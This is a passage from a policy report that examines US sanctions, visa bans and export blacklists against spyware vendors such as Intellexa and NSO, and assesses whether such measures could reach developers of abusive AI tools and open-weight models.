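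The programme has a wide reach. Fidler found at least seven supporters whom the government had listed without publishing details of what they knew, including a man who trained a listed person's horses, so vendors would have a reason to investigate their customers. Her plan would also avoid the need to define spyware, because it targets the harm and leaves security researchers alone.

Steps 2 and 3 are the difficult ones. The US government would usually have to call a friendly government's agency a human rights abuser, and forensic evidence rarely proves that spyware led to a particular arrest or killing. Fidler suggests avoiding the diplomatic problem by sanctioning only the vendor. The programme does not forbid this, but she found no case where it had been done.

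This route could work against a company that sells AI surveillance tools to a repressive police force. It fits nudify apps poorly, because the abuser is usually a private customer, perhaps a classmate, and the government would be unlikely to list that customer first. Listing the operator as the main abuser would raise the same question as an Entity List entry and would have to meet a higher standard, because the human rights abuse must be serious.

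### The visa policy

In February 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken approved visa bans for people involved in the misuse of commercial spyware. The bans are based on section 212(a)(3)(C) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, which, unlike the sanctions statute, does not require a declared emergency.

The policy covers people who misuse spyware and those who "facilitate or derive financial benefit" from misuse, according to The Record's *US announces visa restriction policy targeting spyware abuses*. That includes people who develop the technology or control companies that supply it to governments. The State Department can also bar their spouses and children, and the children may be of any age, according to Paganini (2024), *U.S. Gov imposes visa restrictions on individuals misusing Commercial Spyware*. Financial sanctions do not automatically cover relatives, so a visa ban may matter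 even to a vendor who never visits the United States if, for example, the vendor's daughter studies there.

The State Department applied the policy to 13 people in April 2024, according to its *Promoting Accountability for the Misuse of Commercial Spyware* (2024). Some of them may have been relatives of people in the spyware trade, so fewer than 13 may have worked in it. The department announced a second round in September 2024 but referred only to "multiple individuals".

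The department did not publish the names or countries of the 13, as WorldECR's *US imposes spyware sanctions in wake of human rights reports* (2024) noted. American law makes individual visa records confidential. Anonymity also spares allied governments some embarrassment, but it weakens the measure because banks, investors and employers don't know whom to avoid, and outsiders cannot check whether the department chose the right people. Fidler considers the policy a good first step but notes that it lacks the financial penalties and reputational damage of sanctions.

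According to Nextgov's *State Department to levy visa restrictions on spyware abusers* (2024), it was unclear when the policy came out how it would affect developers in Israel, whose citizens can make short visits to the United States without a visa. However, travellers who use the visa waiver must still be admissible, so an Israeli whom the State Department has excluded should not be able to enter that way.

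People on the SDN list under the cyber order are already banned from entering the United States. The visa policy is therefore most useful against people the government does not want to name, or whose assets it lacks enough evidence to freeze.

The spyware policy would not cover most AI developers, since it concerns technology for governments. But the statute behind it is broad, and the State Department used a visa ban in response to the Prince Group's online scams in 2026. A Secretary of State could write a similar policy for people who build or sell AI tools for sexual abuse or fraud.

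### Sanctions involving AI

The Treasury has sanctioned at least one organization that ran its own AI system for abuse. In December 2024, it sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE), a Moscow organization founded by the nationalist writer Aleksandr Dugin, and its director, Valery Korovin. According to the Treasury, CGE worked with Russian military intelligence, the GRU, to spread disinformation about candidates in that year's US presidential election.

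CGE used generative AI to write false stories quickly and distributed them through at least 100 websites, many of which imitated news outlets to make the stories seem to confirm one another. It also manipulated a video to support false accusations against a vice-presidential candidate. CGE built its own server for the AI tools because foreign hosting companies might have blocked it. The GRU helped pay for the server and the rent on the apartment that housed it. The Treasury did not name the models, but a group can normally run a model on its own server only if the weights are open or stolen.

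The Treasury sanctioned CGE for interfering in an election, under a separate 2018 order, and for acting on behalf of the GRU, which was already under sanctions. Neither ground depended on CGE's use of AI, so the Treasury could have sanctioned it even if its staff had written every story by hand. The Treasury did not sanction whoever developed the models CGE used.

Further US sanctions over election interference have become less likely. The White House said in June 2025 that cyber sanctions "do not apply to election-related activities", according to A&O Shearman's *Trump White House issues executive order on cybersecurity*. But Trump's order left the clause on election interference in place, so a later administration could use it again.

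No sanctions designation in 2025 or 2026 appears to be based on building an abusive AI system. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported that regulators were increasingly concerned about fraud using AI-enabled tools, but the sanctions it highlighted were against a scam network in Southeast Asia and North Korean IT worker schemes. The U.S. Treasury Department said it also used the amended cyber order against 29 targets in a campaign against scams and cybercrime, following its action against the Prince Group in October 2025.

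The nearest precedents for AI developers concern other kinds of tools. In February 2026 OFAC sanctioned Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian exploit broker, and six other targets over the theft and sale of US government hacking tools (OFAC, *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network*, 2026). Zelenyuk, like Silayev, was a seller. OFAC also warned that people who dealt with any of the seven could face sanctions.

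Two earlier measures penalized developers for what their AI did. The Treasury banned investment in SenseTime in 2021, partly because its facial recognition software could identify people as Uyghur, but did not freeze the company's assets. In July 2023, the European Union froze the assets of NtechLab and Tevian, whose facial recognition software the Moscow authorities used against protesters. Both cases involved identifiable companies and government customers.

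### Tornado Cash and freely published code

Sanctions cut people off from property and services, and it is unclear how they apply to software that anyone can copy. The main test so far is Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency. A user sends a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, to a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The user can later withdraw the same amount to a new address by proving cryptographically that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one.

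In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change or stop the main contracts. After that, the contracts ran automatically for anyone who used them.

OFAC added Tornado Cash to the SDN List in August 2022. It said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Critics replied that $7 billion was roughly the total that had passed through the service, including lawful transfers. GitHub, the American site that hosted the code, took it down and suspended the developers' accounts. In September, OFAC explained that Americans could still copy, publish and discuss the code, as long as they did not use it for a prohibited transaction.

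Six users sued, with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. One had wanted to donate to Ukraine anonymously. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. Judge Don Willett's reasoning ran as follows:

1. The emergency-powers statute lets the President block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest.
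2. Property is something a person can own, and an owner can keep others out.
3. Nobody can keep anyone out of the unchangeable contracts. Even under sanctions, North Korean hackers could go on using them.
4. The Treasury's regulations also count contracts and services as property, but this code has no second party to make it a contract, and it is a tool for a service, not a service in itself.

Willett acknowledged the danger of money laundering but left it to Congress to update the statute. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025, and a federal judge in Texas then barred it from enforcing the old designation.

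OFAC sanctioned Roman Semenov, a developer of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, in August 2023 and kept him on its list when it removed the service. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on charges of money laundering and violating sanctions.

### The exemption for informational materials

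The emergency-powers statute also bars the President from directly or indirectly blocking the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress added this protection in 1988 and widened it in 1994 to cover any format or means of transmission. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, artworks and CD-ROMs. In 2020 two federal judges relied on the protection to block restrictions on the video app TikTok, reasoning that its users shared this kind of material.

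Treasury regulations generally limit the exemption to works that already exist when the transaction takes place, so an American can import a finished film from a listed person but cannot commission a new one.

### Could sanctions reach an open-weight model?

If a foreign developer fine-tuned an image model for sexual abuse and posted the weights on Hugging Face, the Treasury could try to sanction the model itself, as it did Tornado Cash's contracts. *Van Loon* would be a strong precedent against this, because the developer cannot keep anyone from using the weights once people have downloaded them. The statute's exemption for information is another obstacle. The weights are a finished file that people exchange for free, and the exemption protects such files in any format if they count as information.

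The government would have reasonable replies. Tornado Cash's developers had given up all control of the contracts that *Van Loon* protected, and the ruling did not protect contracts that somebody could still change. The owner of a Hugging Face page can delete or replace the files. The developer may also keep rights under a licence, which are a kind of property interest. A court might decide that a model is a machine for making pictures and that only the pictures are information. *Van Loon* also does not bind courts outside the Fifth Circuit.

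These replies are much stronger for the developer's own page than for copies on other people's computers. Whether the exemption covers weights is harder to predict, since no court appears to have considered the question. In its Iran programme, the Treasury denies the exemption to software under export controls, but published weights fall outside those controls.

The Treasury would do better to list the developer, as it did with Semenov. Hugging Face, an American company, would probably have to close the developer's account, because hosting it is a service to the developer. Other people could still upload their own copies, and OFAC's guidance on Tornado Cash suggests that Americans could do so lawfully if they had no dealings with the developer.

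Neither *Van Loon* nor the exemption is much help to the operator of a nudify site or a hosted model. The operator owns accounts, domains and income that OFAC can freeze, and creates each image only after the customer pays.

### Which AI developers would feel it

Sanctions would do the most damage to an identified developer who has a bank account and a business that needs suppliers. The foreigners Microsoft named in the Storm-2139 case are plausible targets because their alleged conduct comes close to the cyber order's criteria on unauthorized access and support. But the Treasury would still have to find that the group posed a significant threat to the United States, which is hard to argue for a few thousand abusive images.

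The effect of financial sanctions would depend on where each defendant lived. The defendants in Britain and Hong Kong could lose their bank accounts and cards. The defendant in Iran would lose little, because US sanctions already cut Iranians off from most American services.

The owners of CrushAI would also have much to lose from sanctions, if the government could identify them. Listing them would require Meta, Cloudflare and every other American supplier to drop their company, which is now each supplier's choice. The sanctions would also cover any new company they majority-owned.

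Large AI companies are even more exposed. If the Treasury put Zhipu on the SDN List, American funds could not trade its Hong Kong shares and most international banks would avoid it. This would hurt Zhipu far more than its Entity List entry, but the wish to avoid friction with Beijing, which held up DeepSeek's listing, would be an even stronger reason not to do so.

A pseudonymous developer who takes cryptocurrency has less to fear from sanctions. OFAC has published the cryptocurrency addresses of listed people since 2018, and exchanges that check the list refuse money from those addresses. Companies that issue dollar-linked tokens can freeze the tokens at a listed address. But the developer can create a new address in seconds, and investigators then have to find it. Intermediaries are more vulnerable. If OFAC listed the operator of a nudify site, an American "dealer" who collects the site's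 payments through Venmo would be breaking the law by continuing, and might stop.

Someone who gives away a fine-tuned model under a username earns no revenue from it to freeze and may never need a bank to distribute it. The State Department cannot refuse that person a visa without knowing who they are. If investigators identified the developer, a sanctions listing could still lead a bank to close the developer's account, but it would not take the model out of circulation.

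## What happened to the spyware trade after the measures

Intellexa appears to have fewer customers than before the Treasury sanctioned it in 2024, and NSO came close to collapse after the Commerce Department blacklisted it in 2021. Both companies' spyware is still in use, though, and the trade as a whole has kept attracting money and buyers. It is hard to say how much of the damage the US blacklists caused, because researchers, journalists, phone makers and courts were also putting pressure on both companies.

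### How researchers count Predator's customers

Intellexa does not name its customers, so outsiders have to infer them from the servers that Predator uses. The most regular counts come from Recorded Future, an American company that sells information about hackers and other threats. An attack with Predator usually starts with a link to a delivery server, which poses as a harmless website and attacks the phone's browser. Recorded Future works back from there:

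1. It finds delivery servers by their unusual settings and domain names. Nearly a quarter of the domains it found up to early 2024 imitated news sites.
2. It follows traffic from those servers through relays, which are there to hide the customer, to a fixed internet address in a particular country.
3. It treats that address as probably the customer's and looks for supporting clues, such as domain names in a local language or connections from possible victims in the same country.

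Recorded Future's *Predator Spyware Operators Rebuild Multi-Tier Infrastructure to Target Mobile Devices* (2024) identified probable customers in at least 11 countries, including Angola, Egypt, Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia. The data ran to mid-January 2024, six months after the US added four Intellexa companies to its Entity List, so the listing had not ended Predator's use.

The method counts operators but does not measure how many phones they infected or what they paid. It also depends on new servers resembling known ones, so use can appear to fall when servers are only better hidden.

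### The fall and return in 2024

Predator's servers went offline in large numbers twice. The first time was in October 2023, just after the French security company Sekoia published a description of them. The operators began rebuilding within weeks and finished by early January. The US imposed no new sanctions in those months, so exposure alone was probably enough to cause the drop.

The second drop is harder to explain. Recorded Future published its findings on 1 March 2024, and the operators immediately took down most of the rebuilt servers. The Treasury sanctioned Intellexa four days later, on 5 March, so server counts cannot separate the effect of the sanctions from that of the publication.

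Intellexa then became much less visible for some months, according to CyberScoop's *Sanctioned and exposed, Predator spyware maker group has gone awfully quiet*. SC Media reported that Clement Lecigne, who tracks spyware at Google, said the sanctions "definitely caused a bit of harm". He thought Intellexa might have lost a few customers and said its dealings with the companies that sold it exploits had suffered, but he gave no figures.

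The lull was smaller than it appeared. Recorded Future's *Predator Spyware Infrastructure Returns Following Exposure and Sanctions* (2024) showed that the operators had started registering domains for a third set of servers in January 2024, before either event. That set more than doubled between 1 June and 1 August, while the sanctions were in force. Much of it seemed to serve Angola, and one group of servers suggested a customer in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that Recorded Future had not seen before. The operators had also added another relay, which made customers harder to trace.

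Julian-Ferdinand Vögele, a researcher at Recorded Future, argued that Predator's return did not prove the sanctions had failed. He said in CyberScoop's *Predator spyware resurfaces with signs of activity, Recorded Future says* that Intellexa had been forced to replace exposed servers and might still be losing business because of its reputation.

The same problem of timing arose when the Congolese operation stopped about two weeks after Recorded Future described it on 5 September 2024, because the Treasury announced its second round of sanctions on 16 September.

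### Lower activity in 2025

By June 2025 Predator was active again in several countries but had fewer operators than before, according to Recorded Future's *Predator Still Active, with New Client and Corporate Links Identified* (2025). Angola's operator had gone quiet in the autumn and resumed early in 2025. Recorded Future also found a customer in Mozambique that began using Predator in the first half of 2024, around the time of the first sanctions. Another group of servers, possibly in eastern Europe, ran only from August to November 2024. Recorded Future thought the second round of sanctions might have ended that operation, but the servers may have been only a test system.

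Vögele (2025), in *Intellexa’s Global Corporate Web*, reported that less Predator infrastructure was visible in 2025 than in 2024. By then he could also identify active customers by their systems' regular contact with a central group of servers linked to a Czech company, FoxITech. Systems in Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan, Angola and Mongolia were still contacting these servers late in the year. Those in Egypt, Trinidad and Tobago, and Botswana had stopped between March and June, but these customers may only have moved to new servers rather than given up Predator.

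Even a continuing connection is weak evidence of new sales, because a government that bought a licence before the sanctions could go on using it for years. Some of the sanctions' effect may therefore appear only when contracts come up for renewal.

### The leaked Intellexa files

In December 2025 the Greek outlet Inside Story, the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* and the WAV Research Collective published an investigation based on internal Intellexa documents and training videos. Amnesty International's technical staff checked some of the material against their own forensic evidence and judged it genuine. Amnesty's *To Catch a Predator* describes a video from mid-2023 in which an instructor uses TeamViewer, an ordinary remote-access program, to open a customer's live system. At least ten customers' systems appear on screen under code names.

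The video helps to fill in the years before the sanctions. Intellexa had bought seven TeamViewer licences in June 2021, and Amnesty had independently counted seven likely customers that September. Together with Recorded Future's work, this gives a rough series:

| Date | Evidence | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Amnesty International's survey of Predator servers | 7 likely active |
| Mid-2023 | Code names in the leaked video | At least 10, not all necessarily active |
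| January 2024 | Recorded Future's tracing of servers | At least 11 countries |
| August 2024 | The same method, during the rebuilding | 4 groups of servers, 3 of them active |
| Late 2025 | Contact with the central servers, from Vögele | 4 countries, and probably Iraq |

The series suggests growth until early 2024 and a decline afterwards. But the methods differ from row to row, and the later counts are more likely to be too low because Intellexa was hiding better by then.

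The leak also shows that the Entity List interfered little with Intellexa's daily work. Its staff seem to have relied on Microsoft Teams, an American product, into 2024, shortly before the company came under financial sanctions. Trade records also show that in October 2023, three months after the listing, PULSE FZCO, which Vögele thinks was probably a front for Intellexa, sent goods worth about $12.4 million to a firm in Kazakhstan that had previously imported surveillance equipment for the country. PULSE FZCO also shipped goods to Botswana's intelligence service that month, and Predator servers linked to Botswana appeared about a month later.

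Other evidence shows that attacks continued after the sanctions. In summer 2025 a human rights lawyer from Pakistan's Balochistan province received a WhatsApp link that Amnesty attributes to Predator. Google warned the owners of several hundred accounts in various countries that Predator operators had probably targeted them. It also linked Intellexa to at least 15 of the 70 zero-days its analysts had documented since 2021, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified*.

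Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted by Predator* (2025) quotes Google's conclusion that Intellexa was "evading restrictions and thriving". Recorded Future reported the same day that activity had slowed. Both findings can be true, because Google looked at exploits and targets while Recorded Future looked at servers, and a vendor with fewer customers can still attack many people and buy good exploits. The figure of 15 also covers more than two years before the financial sanctions, so it cannot show whether Intellexa's output rose or fell afterwards. "Active" seems a safer description than "thriving".

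### NSO's finances after November 2021

NSO was already in a weak position when the United States added it to the Entity List. It owed about $500 million, largely because of a 2019 buyout that valued the company at around $1 billion. Within three weeks of the listing, the credit rating agency Moody's cut NSO's rating to eight levels below investment grade and warned that NSO might break the terms of its loans. Isaac Benbenisti, whom NSO had just chosen as its next chief executive, resigned before taking over.

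The listing made lending to NSO or buying it less attractive, though it forbade neither. In 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris discussed buying NSO's hacking technology but withdrew after the White House objected. That August NSO cut about 100 of its 700 jobs, and its co-founder Shalev Hulio stepped down as chief executive. In 2023, after lenders had foreclosed, another founder, Omri Lavie, took control of the company.

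Financial pressure may also have made NSO more dangerous for a time. The *Financial Times* reported in 2022 that Hulio had proposed selling to riskier customers to keep up with the debt. Sanctions can create this temptation when they leave a vendor short of cash but still able to sell.

The WhatsApp damages trial in 2025 produced the clearest figures on the company:

- NSO lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024.
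- It had $5.1 million in the bank in 2024 and was spending about $10 million a month.
- It and its parent company employed between 350 and 380 people, about half of NSO's workforce in 2022.

If NSO spent $10 million a month throughout 2024, or $120 million in all, a loss of $12 million would imply income of about $108 million. That would be less than half its reported 2020 revenue of $243 million, although the monthly figure may not have held all year. NSO also had a reason to look poor, since the jury was deciding how much to punish it.

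Even so, NSO could afford to develop spyware. Its research spending rose from $52 million in 2023 to $59 million in 2024. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found with high confidence that someone had used Pegasus in 2026 to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a supporter of Serbia's student protests. That finding is separate from WhatsApp's claims about new phishing attempts, for which Judge Hamilton found too little evidence.

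NSO also paid to fight the measures against it. It spent more than $1 million on Washington lobbyists in some years and financed six years of litigation against WhatsApp. These costs were significant for a company losing $12 million a year, though small next to its research budget.

### The sale to American investors

In October 2025 NSO confirmed that an American investment group had invested tens of millions of dollars and taken a controlling stake. The Israeli newspaper *Calcalist* reported that the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds led the group. Lavie's involvement ended. NSO's headquarters stayed in Israel, where the defence ministry still controls exports.

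NSO's sale price is some evidence of damage. The company was worth about $1 billion in 2019. Paragon, an Israeli rival that had never been on the Entity List, reportedly sold for about $500 million up front in December 2024, also to an American buyer. But Paragon did not have NSO's debts, lawsuits or notoriety, so the difference in price cannot be attributed to the Entity List alone.

The sale was an odd result of the listing, which helped make NSO cheap but did not bar Americans from buying it. Vögele sees such purchases as part of a wider split in the trade, in which some blacklisted vendors seek respectability and Western customers through new owners while others move to countries with less oversight.

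### Investors and middlemen

The Atlantic Council's dataset covers the trade more broadly. For the first edition, Roberts and colleagues included a vendor if it had advertised spyware, if journalists or researchers had described it as selling spyware, or if court records or leaks showed that it did. They then used company registries and other public records to find its investors, suppliers, owners and senior staff. The resulting dataset listed 435 entities in 42 countries, including 95 investors.

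Graham and colleagues added 130 entities in the second edition, of which four were vendors. They also reclassified some entities and dropped others, which brought the total to 561. Only 43 of the additions were new in 2024, and the researchers had not found many of the others before, so the rise does not mean that the trade grew by 29 percent in a year.

The most striking change was the growth in American investors. The researchers found 20 new ones, which raised the total from 11 to 31, more than in any other country. They include AE Industrial Partners, which bought Paragon, and the firm that invested in Candiru. The dataset counts investors, not dollars, so it doesn't show how much more money came in. Still, the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that US policy had deterred American investors from spyware in general.

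The dataset is a poor test of whether sanctions closed vendors down, because the researchers counted a company as active if they found neither evidence of activity in 2024 nor a record of its closure. A vendor that had quietly stopped trading would therefore still appear as active. Registries in Israel, India and the United Arab Emirates, among other places, publish too little to show whether such vendors have closed.

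A sanctioned vendor could also keep selling through middlemen. For a March 2026 Atlantic Council brief, Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold held anonymous interviews with people from hacking companies, security researchers and some of the middlemen. They distinguish brokers, who buy flaws or parts of exploits and sell them on, from resellers, who repackage a whole product and add training or support. A single exploit may pass through several brokers, and resellers often work from countries with light regulation. Government buyers may not know who made what they are buying. The brief does not measure whether sales through middlemen increased after 2021.

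### Competing explanations

Public exposure best explains the sudden drops in Predator servers, since one of them happened months before the financial sanctions. It can also put a vendor out of business without a US listing. QuaDream, another Israeli spyware company, reportedly began closing down in April 2023, days after Microsoft and Citizen Lab exposed its work, although it was already in financial trouble. But Intellexa recovered from exposure within about three months in 2023. Exposure alone therefore probably doesn't explain why activity stayed lower into 2025, and sanctions are a plausible additional cause.

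Phone makers kept patching the flaws that spyware exploits and made new ones harder to find. Recorded Future lists three likely reasons for Predator's decline in 2024: public reporting, government action and the rising cost of exploits, especially for iPhones. The higher cost would have affected every vendor, but sanctioned vendors also faced more difficult banking and nervous suppliers.

Some of the apparent decline may reflect better concealment. Predator's operators stopped imitating local news sites and chose domain names made of random English words. They also moved many servers behind Cloudflare, which hides a site's true address. Egypt's system stopped contacting the central servers in March 2025, but Infosecurity Magazine reported that the leaked material contained evidence of active Egyptian clients.

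**Other vendors.** Customers who left Intellexa or NSO could buy elsewhere. Google identified who was behind 42 of the 90 zero-days it tracked in 2025, and commercial spyware vendors had definitely or probably used 18 of those 42, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. Google cautions that its totals include only detected and disclosed flaws. The count is not evidence that any particular customer switched, but it suggests that the measures have not greatly reduced the supply of exploits.

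Other governments also acted. In late 2021 Israel reportedly cut the list of countries to which its companies could sell hacking tools from 102 to 37, which would have hurt NSO even without a US listing. American pressure may have prompted the cut, in which case it was partly an indirect effect of the listing. In Greece, police raided Intellexa's offices, and in February 2026 a court convicted four executives linked to the company, including its founder, Tal Dilian, over the use of Predator. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) reports that they face up to eight years in prison. For spyware executives who live or travel in Europe, the risk of prison may be more frightening than an American asset freeze.

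### Why no study isolates the effect of sanctions

A proper test would compare vendors that the US blacklisted with similar ones that it did not, before and after the listings. This is difficult because the US chose companies that were already notorious, which would have faced lawsuits and lost customers anyway. There are also only a few dozen known vendors, and they differ greatly in size, debt and technology. Their sales are secret, so researchers rely on indirect evidence such as servers, company records and exploits.

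Publishing findings also changes what researchers are measuring. When Recorded Future publishes a list of Predator servers, the operators take them down, so the next count is lower even if no customer has left. The best evidence of the sanctions' effects would come from bank records, unpaid suppliers or refused contracts, but almost none of it is public. The NSO trial and the Intellexa leak came closest to providing it, but NSO's figures cover only two years, and Amnesty's analysis of the leak concentrates on how Predator works and who could see its data rather than on Intellexa's accounts.

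The blacklists probably raised costs and drove away some investors, customers and suppliers, but the evidence is not enough to estimate how much spying they prevented.

### What carries over to AI tools

Some of these findings should apply to any identifiable business that depends on other companies. NSO's failed sale shows that a listing can deter buyers even when the law allows the deal. An AI company that depends on American or European investors could have the same trouble, although Zhipu's share sale in Hong Kong shows that a company with investors closer to home may not. Sellers of AI tools can use front companies and resellers just as easily. Public exposure should also work against abusive services that run on servers, and it is much cheaper than a lawsuit. But a nudify site has less to rebuild than Intellexa, so it could return in less than the three months Predator took.

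The biggest difference between spyware and harmful AI systems is that spyware depends on scarce exploits. Brokers have advertised up to $20 million for a single way into the latest phones, and a patch can make it useless overnight. Losing a lender or supplier therefore hurts a spyware vendor, which must keep raising money to stay in business. Someone who has fine-tuned an image model has no such need to keep spending, because the file will work as well in five years as it does today. Hosted models are more like spyware, because the provider can close a gap in its safeguards much as Apple patches a flaw in the iPhone.

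Spyware vendors also depend on a few large contracts. Losing two customers seriously harms a vendor that has about ten, each paying millions. A nudify service that charges cents per picture can lose thousands of users with little effect, and diplomatic pressure can't reach those users. However, state customers sometimes protect their suppliers, as Israel reportedly did when it seized NSO's documents, and the anonymous operator of a nudify site cannot expect such protection.

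Finally, governments that buy spyware still depend on the vendor after the purchase. Intellexa's staff could log in to customers' systems to fix problems, and Predator would soon stop working on new phones without new exploits. Harming the vendor therefore eventually affects its customers too. By contrast, someone who has downloaded an altered open-weight model can keep using it without further help from the person who altered it.

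## Removal from the lists, court review and political use

The US government says it blacklists companies partly to change their behaviour, so a company that reforms needs a way off the lists. The agencies that add names also decide whether to remove them, and courts rarely overrule the agencies.

### Petitioning the Treasury

Anyone on the SDN List can ask for removal, and OFAC accepts two kinds of argument on its request form. The person can argue that the sanction had no basis when OFAC imposed it, perhaps because OFAC confused two people or because the person had already left the company. They can also argue that circumstances have changed since then, for example because they resigned or because the company closed or stopped the harmful activity.

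Petitioners may propose remedies, but they must show that something has changed, not just promise to reform. OFAC warns that it may penalize a petitioner who transfers assets to another listed person, so an owner who hands shares to a sanctioned partner to get off the list risks a penalty.

OFAC estimates that the form takes about an hour to complete. It requires five years of addresses, jobs, income and contact details, every bank account and cryptocurrency wallet, and all dealings with other listed people. A spyware executive who answered honestly would reveal a good deal to the Treasury about how the business moves its money.

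Petitioners learn much less about the government's evidence. They can request a "courtesy document", a redacted list of the unclassified sources behind the decision. The Treasury's new online portal outlines the stages of a review, which can include questionnaires and a reinvestigation, according to Thompson Hine's *OFAC Launches New Portal for Requesting Removal from a Sanctions List* (2026). The rules set no deadline for an answer.

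OFAC also removes names in bulk. In July 2026, it dropped 84 people and companies in a review meant to make compliance easier (Mion, 2026, *Treasury removes more than 80 people, companies from sanctions list*).

### Asking the Entity List committee

A listed company's request for removal goes through the same steps as a proposal to add a name, except that the End-User Review Committee must agree unanimously, so one agency can block it. An agency that loses the vote can appeal the decision to a higher level, but the company cannot, because BIS treats the committee's decision as final.

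The procedure does not specify what a company must prove. When BIS removed several Chinese entries in November 2025, it applied the listing test in reverse, finding that the companies did not pose "a significant risk" of acting against US interests (BIS (2025)). The unanimity rule probably matters less than it seems, because all the agencies answer to the President.

### What courts will examine

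A sanctioned person can sue the Treasury, but National Law Review's *Getting Off the SDN List* says removal usually starts with a petition. In such a lawsuit, judges do not decide for themselves whether the accusation is true.

| Measure | What a court will usually examine |
|---|---|
| SDN List | Whether the Treasury's file gives the decision a reasonable basis, and whether the Treasury stayed within its legal powers |
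| Entity List | Whether BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers |
| Visa ban | Almost nothing, if the government gives a legitimate reason |

In an SDN case, the government can show the judge classified evidence that the other side never sees. WhatsApp could not do this in its contempt motion against NSO. Foreigners without property or a presence in the United States usually cannot claim the constitutional right to a fair hearing. The Tornado Cash users won on the separate question of whether the statute covered the code.

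The Entity List is even harder to challenge because Congress exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people normally sue federal agencies. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS listed in 2020 over alleged forced labour, argued that Congress had not authorized listings on human rights grounds. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing. That ruling would help BIS if it ever listed a foreign maker of abusive AI tools for harming the people depicted.

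Judges are more willing to intervene when a measure restricts speech. In July 2026, a judge restored Alibaba's access to Washington lobbyists while considering whether a lobbying ban tied to a Pentagon blacklist was constitutional (Stanciuc, 2026, *Alibaba wins reprieve from US lobbying ban*).

### Sandvine's removal

The Commerce Department removed Sandvine, the Canadian maker of the network equipment that Egypt used to block news sites, from the Entity List on 21 October 2024. The company had overhauled its leadership, set up an ethics committee to vet business decisions and pulled out of 32 non-democratic countries, and was leaving another 24, according to BIS's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024). The Commerce and State departments promised to monitor its progress.

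Access Now's *Proceed with caution* (2024) welcomed the reforms but objected that BIS removed Sandvine from the list about a month after the company announced them in a press release. Sandvine had given itself until 31 March 2025 to end its service in Egypt, so BIS removed it before it had finished leaving a country whose conduct had helped put it on the list.

Access Now asked the government to publish its removal criteria and set a probation period, with public reports and relisting for companies that broke their promises. The government does not appear to have done either. Sandvine renamed itself AppLogic Networks in 2025, which makes its record a little harder to follow.

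Even so, this is the best evidence that a listing can change what a company does. Investors pushed through a change of ownership, and the company gave up business in dozens of countries. Unlike a vendor that sells only spyware, it had ordinary customers to fall back on, such as telephone companies in democracies.

### The Intellexa removals

On 30 December 2025 the Treasury took Merom Harpaz, Andrea Gambazzi and Sara Hamou off the SDN List. It said they had petitioned in the normal way and had each "demonstrated measures to separate themselves from the Intellexa Consortium" (Insurance Journal, 2026). An official told CyberScoop that the circumstances behind the sanctions no longer applied, which is the second of OFAC's two tests (*Treasury removes Intellexa spyware-linked trio from sanctions list*). The Treasury published no evidence.

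The timing of the removals angered critics. Earlier that month, Google and Amnesty International had reported that Predator was still in use. On 10 December, Senate committee staff from both parties asked for a briefing on Intellexa's evasion of sanctions. The removals came before any briefing, according to a letter from Senator Bennet's office, *Letter to Bessent and Rubio re Commercial Spyware Sanctions Delistings* (2026). Natalia Krapiva of Access Now told The Record that the public deserved to see proof that the three executives had left Intellexa (*Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa*).

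Hamou was one of four people convicted in the case involving Tal Dilian's company. On 26 February 2026, the Athens court found her guilty of unlawfully accessing information systems and violating the privacy of communications (Human Rights Watch, *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty*, 2026). The defendants remain free while they appeal, according to The Record.

The verdict does not prove that the Treasury was wrong to remove Hamou, because the case concerned spying in 2020 and 2021 and Hamou could have left the business since. Removing people who leave also makes sense, because it gives others a reason to quit. But OFAC's form has a question about legal proceedings anywhere in the world, and the Treasury could have waited two months for the verdict. Sandvine's reforms were at least public, so outsiders could debate whether they were enough.

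### NSO's campaign

NSO has spent years trying to get off the Entity List. In *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?*, Panagiotopoulos (2026) counts at least $7.6 million in lobbying fees from 2020 to 2024 and another $190,000 in 2025. Since 2018 NSO has reportedly hired more than fifteen lobbying, law and public relations firms. It sought but did not get a meeting with Biden's national security adviser. In May 2025 Trump's National Security Council also turned its lobbyists away.

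After its sale to American investors, NSO appointed David Friedman, Trump's former bankruptcy lawyer and ambassador to Israel, as chairman. Friedman told Israel Hayom (2025) that he would present NSO to the US government as "an asset America needs". He said that NSO's contracts forbid spying on journalists or political rivals and that the company had acted against past misuse. People who appear to be close to NSO call the listing "entirely political" and say the Biden administration never explained it.

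BIS gave a short reason in 2021 but no evidence. Citizen Lab's finding that someone hacked the rector of Belgrade's university with Pegasus in 2026 weakens the claim that abuse has ended. NSO has cited its participation in the Pall Mall Process, a British and French initiative on the responsible use of spyware. Officials from both countries replied that they had never invited NSO and that anyone could contribute to the consultation.

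American ownership seems unlikely to make the listing redundant while NSO remains an Israeli company, though Panagiotopoulos suggests it could, since the list covers only foreign parties. NSO's owners could move work to a new American company, which BIS could not list, but that company would still need a licence to send controlled technology to NSO in Israel.

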